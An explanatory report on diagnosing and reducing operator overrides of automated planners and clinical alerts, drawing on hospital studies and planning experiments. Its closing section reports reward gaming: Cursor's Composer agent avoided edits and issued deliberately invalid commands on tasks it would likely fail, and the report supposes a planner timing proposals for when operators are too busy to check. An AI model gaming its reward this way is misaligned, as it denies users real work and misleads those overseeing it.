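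## Changing the objective and checking whether overrides fall

An organisation that keeps good records of overrides can look for the faults that cause them, fix those faults and check whether overrides fall. If operators refuse plans because the objective ignores enemy fire, adding a term for exposure to it should lead them to accept more plans. If it doesn't, the analyst was probably wrong about the cause. Some hospitals already review their alerts in a similar way.

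### Angry comments and broken rules

At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student reviewing overridden alerts noticed that some comments sounded angry. Some of the rules behind those alerts turned out to be broken. Comments can reveal faults that nobody thought to put on a menu of override reasons, so Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, checked the 120 active rules, out of 282, that had received at least 10 comments in about two years. They read up to 50 comments on each rule and compared the complaints with the patients' records.

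| Verdict | Meaning | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Broken | At least one alert appeared when its own rule said it should not | 62 |
| Could be improved | The alerts followed the rule, but the rule ignored an important fact in a patient's chart | 13 |
| Not broken | Neither fault found | 45 |

More than 60% of the rules were faulty, but a single bad alert was enough to count a rule as faulty, so most alerts may still have been correct.

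Of the faulty rules that Aaron and colleagues found, only the 13 that could be improved clearly resemble an objective with a missing term. The broken rules are more like a planner with a bug or bad data. Most of the faults were therefore not omissions from the rule. However, at least 13 rules had omissions, and the true number may be higher because they counted a rule with both faults as broken.

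They describe three repairs:

| Alert | Complaint | Cause | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium is low or untested in a patient taking digoxin | The level was normal | The alert appeared when the potassium field held text instead of a number | Weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474 |
| Patient with heart disease has no beta blocker | The patient was taking one | The rule left out the drug class that included carvedilol | Other changes to the rule hid the effect |
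| Cyclosporine blood test is due | The patient used only cyclosporine eye drops | The rule ignored how the patient took the drug | No significant fall in alerts |

Half of the digoxin alerts disappeared after the repair, which supports the diagnosis behind it. The complaint about cyclosporine was also correct, but patients with eye drops probably accounted for few of the alerts. An analyst can therefore find a real omission that explains only a small share of the overrides. Aaron and colleagues report the number of alerts after each repair, not the share that clinicians overrode, so it isn't clear whether clinicians accepted more of the remaining alerts.

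The amount of feedback was a poor guide to which rules were faulty. When the researchers ranked rules by how often an alert drew a comment, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the 12 or 13 expected from a random pick. Ranking by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation put 16 faulty rules in the top 20, and ranking with a trained text classifier put 17 there. The hospital group decided to read every override comment, and its maintenance team now gets them all in a daily email with the irritated ones highlighted.

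Override comments can't reveal an alert that never appears. Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, found that such failures are particularly difficult to detect. In a collection of 68 malfunctions from US healthcare institutions, staff had discovered only 5 by reading override reasons. The most common way they learned of a malfunction was through a user's report, for example to a help desk.

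### Summaries of what clinicians wrote

Larger collections of comments take too long to read. Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center wrote 85,886 comments on alerts in a year. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) selected 3,919 comments on eight alerts and had two doctors and the language model GPT-4 summarise them separately. Five experts then rated the summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4's summaries scored 3.4 for completeness, compared with 2.7 for the doctors'. The experts rated the two kinds about equally for clarity, accuracy and usefulness, and found nothing made up in GPT-4's summaries.

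Such summaries are a good source of candidate terms. One alert reminded clinicians to order a particular clotting test for patients on heparin, a blood thinner. According to GPT-4's summary, some clinicians were using a different test. If the alert's rule doesn't cover that test, it may be leaving out a legitimate way to monitor the patient. But GPT-4's instructions covered only reasons and examples, not how often each reason occurred, so the hospital would still have to count the patients affected before deciding what to repair.

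The study tested the summaries, not any repairs based on them. Liu and colleagues mention Clickbusters, an earlier programme at the same hospital in which staff used a ten-step process to review alerts and reduced unnecessary ones by 15%. That figure also measures a change in the number of alerts, which can fall without anyone finding the remaining ones more useful.

### Alerts that did what their designers intended

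The Mayo Clinic started from override counts instead. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, screened about 1,500 alerts that had interrupted hospital staff in the first half of 2023. Eleven of them accounted for nearly half of all overrides. Staff had overridden eight of these 11 at steady rates, between 86% and 99%. A panel of more than thirty specialists attributed those overrides to regulatory requirements for four alerts, design for three and overlapping work for one.

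The alert with the most overrides warned that nobody had verified which medicines a patient took at home. It appeared 303,166 times, and staff overrode it 99% of the time. The warning was true, but doctors saw it if they opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished verifying it. Adding a medical consideration to the rule would not have helped, because the alert appeared at the wrong time.

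Staff overrode the regulatory alerts, but the hospital kept them to meet legal or accreditation standards. A planner's objective can likewise contain a term that operators dislike but the law requires, such as a penalty for flying low over houses. Removing the term would reduce overrides but make the objective worse.

Al Wahsh and colleagues investigated one of the other three alerts in depth. It warned that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Overrides rose sharply in April 2023, around the time the hospital stopped requiring everyone to wear masks. Technical staff found no error in the alert's logic. The alert had originally served infection-control administrators, but a later change made it interrupt bedside nurses, who felt this work was outside their role. The team recommended a silent alert for administrators only.

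They do not report an override rate after the redesign. Even a large fall would be weak evidence for their explanation, because nurses can't override alerts they no longer see.

Before a planning team adds a term to the objective, it should check that the planner had the right data and that its proposals reached people who could act on them.

A failed fix can also help a team correct its diagnosis of why users override alerts. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* describes a hospital where nurses seemed to be ignoring a flu vaccine alert because they thought they needed a doctor's signature to order the vaccine. For five weeks, the hospital randomly assigned patients to the old alert or to one that said no signature was necessary. The new wording hardly reduced the number of alerts per patient per day, so the team looked more closely at when the alert appeared and how nurses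 could respond to it.

### Operators who could change the priorities

Designers can let operators correct a planner's objective. Clare and colleagues tested this in OPS-USERS with 30 participants in three groups. The first group used the original fixed objective, the second could select one of five priorities at a time, and the third could select any combination of them. The priorities were covering the area, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel.

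Selected priorities had a weight of 1, and unselected ones had a weight of 0.05. The exception was destroying targets, which had a weight of 0 when unselected so that the planner wouldn't arrange an attack without permission. Each participant flew two 20-minute missions, one with constant orders and one with orders that changed every five minutes.

| | Fixed | Single choice | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
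| Average changes to the objective | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Visits to the comparison screen that included a change | Not possible | 66.8% | 35.5% |
| Operators who destroyed a target against orders | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall mission performance or in satisfaction with the planner's proposals. People with multiple choice rated their own performance and confidence highest. Those with single choice, an interface suited to orders with one clear priority, found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders put finding targets above everything else.

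An operator who wanted to search and track at once could select both with multiple choice, but had to switch back and forth with single choice. This probably explains much of the difference in the number of changes, and it suggests that people have less correcting to do when they can express what they want in the objective. But these were changes to settings, not refusals of plans. Judged by the number of changes, the fixed planner would look best, because nobody could change it.

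The experiment was also unlikely to reveal a term missing from the objective, because the designers chose priorities that matched the measures they used to judge the participants. One person in the multiple-choice group still wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." With about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate improvement in performance.

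Clare and colleagues leave open whether operators had simply found better weights than the designers. A team could test this by running the planner without an operator, using the weights operators chose at each stage of the mission. If the planner did as well as the operators had, the designers could build those weights in.

### Strategies that improved the search

People can also tell a planner how they would approach a problem. In *Collaborative Planning with Encoding of Users' High-level Strategies*, Kim, Banks and Shah (2017) asked 36 participants to make their own plans for two standard planning problems, one about flying passengers between cities and one about pointing satellites at objects in space. Participants also described their strategies, such as using one aircraft as much as possible. The researchers could translate 53 of the 72 strategies into preferences for an automated planner,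 but the others were too vague.

The planner could break a preference but paid a penalty for doing so, set at 20% of the estimated cost of the whole plan. Kim and colleagues report that the strategies improved plans by 12.6% on average. The six problems differed considerably:

| Problem | Passengers | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Only the actions count | 1.7% better | 2.5% worse |
| Quantities such as fuel also count | 13.0% better | 15.9% better |
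| Timing also counts | 11.5% better | 9.8% better |

The published average matches the average for the four problems in the lower two rows, where the improvements were statistically significant. The average improvement over all six problems is about 8%. In the one case where plans got slightly worse, the planner had already found the best possible plan without help.

These results show that the fault lay in the planner's search rather than its objective. Thirteen of the strategies added a quantity to the formula, such as the number of times the aircraft refuelled, but the researchers scored every plan on the original objective. The strategies had therefore helped the planner find plans that were better by its own formula.

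An analyst can use the same method on an override log. Suppose operators keep removing refuelling stops. If their edited plans score higher on the existing formula, the planner failed to find them and needs a better search or more time. If the edited plans score lower, operators are removing the stops for a reason other than the score, possibly that the formula is missing a term.

### A planner steered from outside

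Sometimes a team can't change the planner's formula, because the software is old or certified for use only in its current form. *Nudging Automated Planners with Learned User Preferences* (Yaman, Eskridge and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for such cases called LEAP (Learning Expertise from Air-Mission Planners). LEAP learns how an expert ranks cargo flights by lateness, type of crew, quality of the rest stops and hours in the air. It then changes the settings and inputs of an existing planner to produce more of the flights the expert prefers.

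For example, if punctuality matters most, LEAP requires the aircraft to land by the due date. If no plan meets that deadline, LEAP extends it six hours at a time until one does. If flying time matters most, LEAP removes the planner's usual penalties for time spent at rest stops.

The first version learned to rank features in a strict order of importance. A feature counted only when plans tied on everything ranked above it. When flying time came first, the system would delay cargo for days to save five minutes in the air. After feedback from an expert, the team added exceptions. LEAP could now ignore a saving in flying time of less than half an hour if it caused more than a day's delay. The first version already had all of the relevant features, but it traded them off in a way that nobody wanted.

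Yaman and colleagues tested LEAP on five missions with every possible order of the four features. On three missions, it always produced the highest-ranked plan, sometimes tied with the ordinary planner. The other two had so few workable plans that LEAP usually made no difference. The test ranked the plans by the same preferences that LEAP was meant to satisfy. It therefore shows that LEAP can steer the planner, but not that the preferences are right or that people would override fewer plans. The team mentions in-person evaluations by experts but reports only the automated experiments.

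### A confirming experiment

To test whether a missing term causes overrides, a team needs to change the objective and nothing else. Suppose the team estimates from the drone log that the objective needs a penalty of 3 points per minute of exposure to enemy fire. The team makes a second version of the planner with this penalty. For each mission, the software picks one version at random to propose a plan, then runs the other in the background and records the plan it would have proposed.

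Running both versions shows where the new term matters. If they choose the same plan, the operator sees the same proposal either way, and the override rate should not change. The analyst should predict a fall only for missions where the two versions disagree. Here is an invented result for 2,000 missions:

| | Without the exposure term | With the exposure term |
|---|---|---|
| The versions disagree (200 missions in each half) | 60% overridden | 15% overridden |
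| The versions agree (800 missions in each half) | 6% overridden | 6% overridden |
| All missions | 16.8% overridden | 7.8% overridden |

If the decisions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 45-point fall is about 37 to 53 points. A similar fall in cases where both versions produce the same plan would suggest a problem with the experiment, since operators would be treating identical plans differently. For example, they might have worked out which version they were using.

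Grouping the missions by the displayed plan's exposure would be a mistake, because the new version proposes dangerous routes only when they have unusually large advantages. Its dangerous routes are therefore not comparable with the old version's.

Operators should see the same screen with both versions of the objective. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices*, a randomised trial, compared an enhanced alert with a commercial one. Clinicians did more than dismiss the alert in 62% of cases with the enhanced design and 28% with the commercial one. If a planning team added a term and improved the display at the same time, it could not tell which change had reduced overrides. The displayed score can also differ between versions, because the new formula subtracts points for exposure, so it would be safest to hide the total from all operators during the experiment.

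Overrides can also fall because the system proposes fewer plans. Some systems propose a plan only when it scores higher than the current one. With exposure in the formula, plan A scores 74 and plan B scores 77, so a planner already following B would not propose A. Operators would have no chance to refuse A, and overrides would fall even if operators had no objection to enemy fire. The team can avoid this by running the experiment at the start of missions, when both versions of the planner have to propose a plan.

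Operators might also prefer the new version's plans for a reason unrelated to exposure, such as shorter routes. The team could check this with a third version that has a dummy term, such as a penalty for flying over even-numbered squares on the map, adjusted to change the plan about as often as the exposure term does. If overrides fall from 60% to 15% with the exposure term but only to 55% with the dummy, changing the plans is not enough to explain the improvement. The team should also check whether the exposure term shortens routes.

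If overrides fall less than predicted, exposure may still be relevant. The penalty may be too low, or operators may have stopped trusting the planner after seeing too many dangerous routes from the old version. Assigning each operator to one version for several weeks would reduce the second problem but require more operators.

Even a clear result would show only what operators object to. The supermarket managers who cut orders after a product ran out would probably have overridden fewer proposals if the system had made the same cuts, but the shelves would have been empty more often. The drone team should therefore compare completed tasks and lost vehicles as well as overrides.

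### Training a model to be accepted

A team that has reduced overrides once may be tempted to automate the process and adjust the planner continuously to raise its acceptance rate. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains one of its models in this way. The model, called Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and can show it as a suggestion. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward used in training:

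| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The programmer accepts the suggestion | 0.75 |
| The programmer rejects the suggestion | −0.25 |
| The model shows nothing | 0 |

If *p* is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Training therefore favours showing suggestions with more than a 25% chance of acceptance and withholding the rest. The real reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

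The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, programmers accepted only about 1% more suggestions, because 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01. For an invented starting acceptance rate of 30%, the numbers would be:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 1,000 | 790 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 38.4% |
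| Accepted | 300 | 303 |
| Not accepted | 700 | 487 |

Programmers would see about 213 fewer unwanted suggestions, which would help because these interrupt their work. But they would receive almost the same number of useful ones, so the acceptance rate would rise mainly because the model showed fewer suggestions.

Withholding proposals can do more harm in a planner. Suppose a planner makes 500 proposals over open sea, of which operators accept 50%, and 500 near enemy guns, of which they accept 10%, for an overall acceptance rate of 30%. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the planner would earn the most by making no proposals near the guns. The acceptance rate would rise to 50%, but operators would accept 250 plans instead of 300 and have to plan the most dangerous missions without help. The team would also lose the refusals that could have shown them what was missing from the objective.

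If unexamined plans go ahead, a planner can also raise acceptance through timing, because busy operators examine fewer plans. A planner that was rewarded for every acceptance and could choose when to make proposals would get more reward by proposing plan A when operators are busiest.

Cursor had a related problem when it trained Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report that part of the reward depended on the edits the agent made. The agent received no penalty for code it did not write, so training encouraged it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Its editing rate fell until the team noticed and changed the reward. The agent also learned to issue deliberately invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because the training process discarded those cases instead of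 penalising them.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test, and that improving the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want. But a planning team that suspects its reward is missing a term can't assume that it captures what users want. The Cursor team discovered the fall in editing because it was also monitoring how often the agent edited code. A planning team could likewise track how many proposals its planner makes, how difficult the missions are and what happens after operators accept.

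Cursor also compared versions of Composer on what happened after an edit. In one test, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. These measures are harder to improve by staying silent or catching people when they are busy, although a bad edit can stay in the code if nobody notices it. A team building a planner could similarly check whether operators are still following a plan an hour after accepting it. In low-risk missions, the team could also have the planner make a small random share of the proposals it would normally withhold, so that it keeps learning which plans people refuse.
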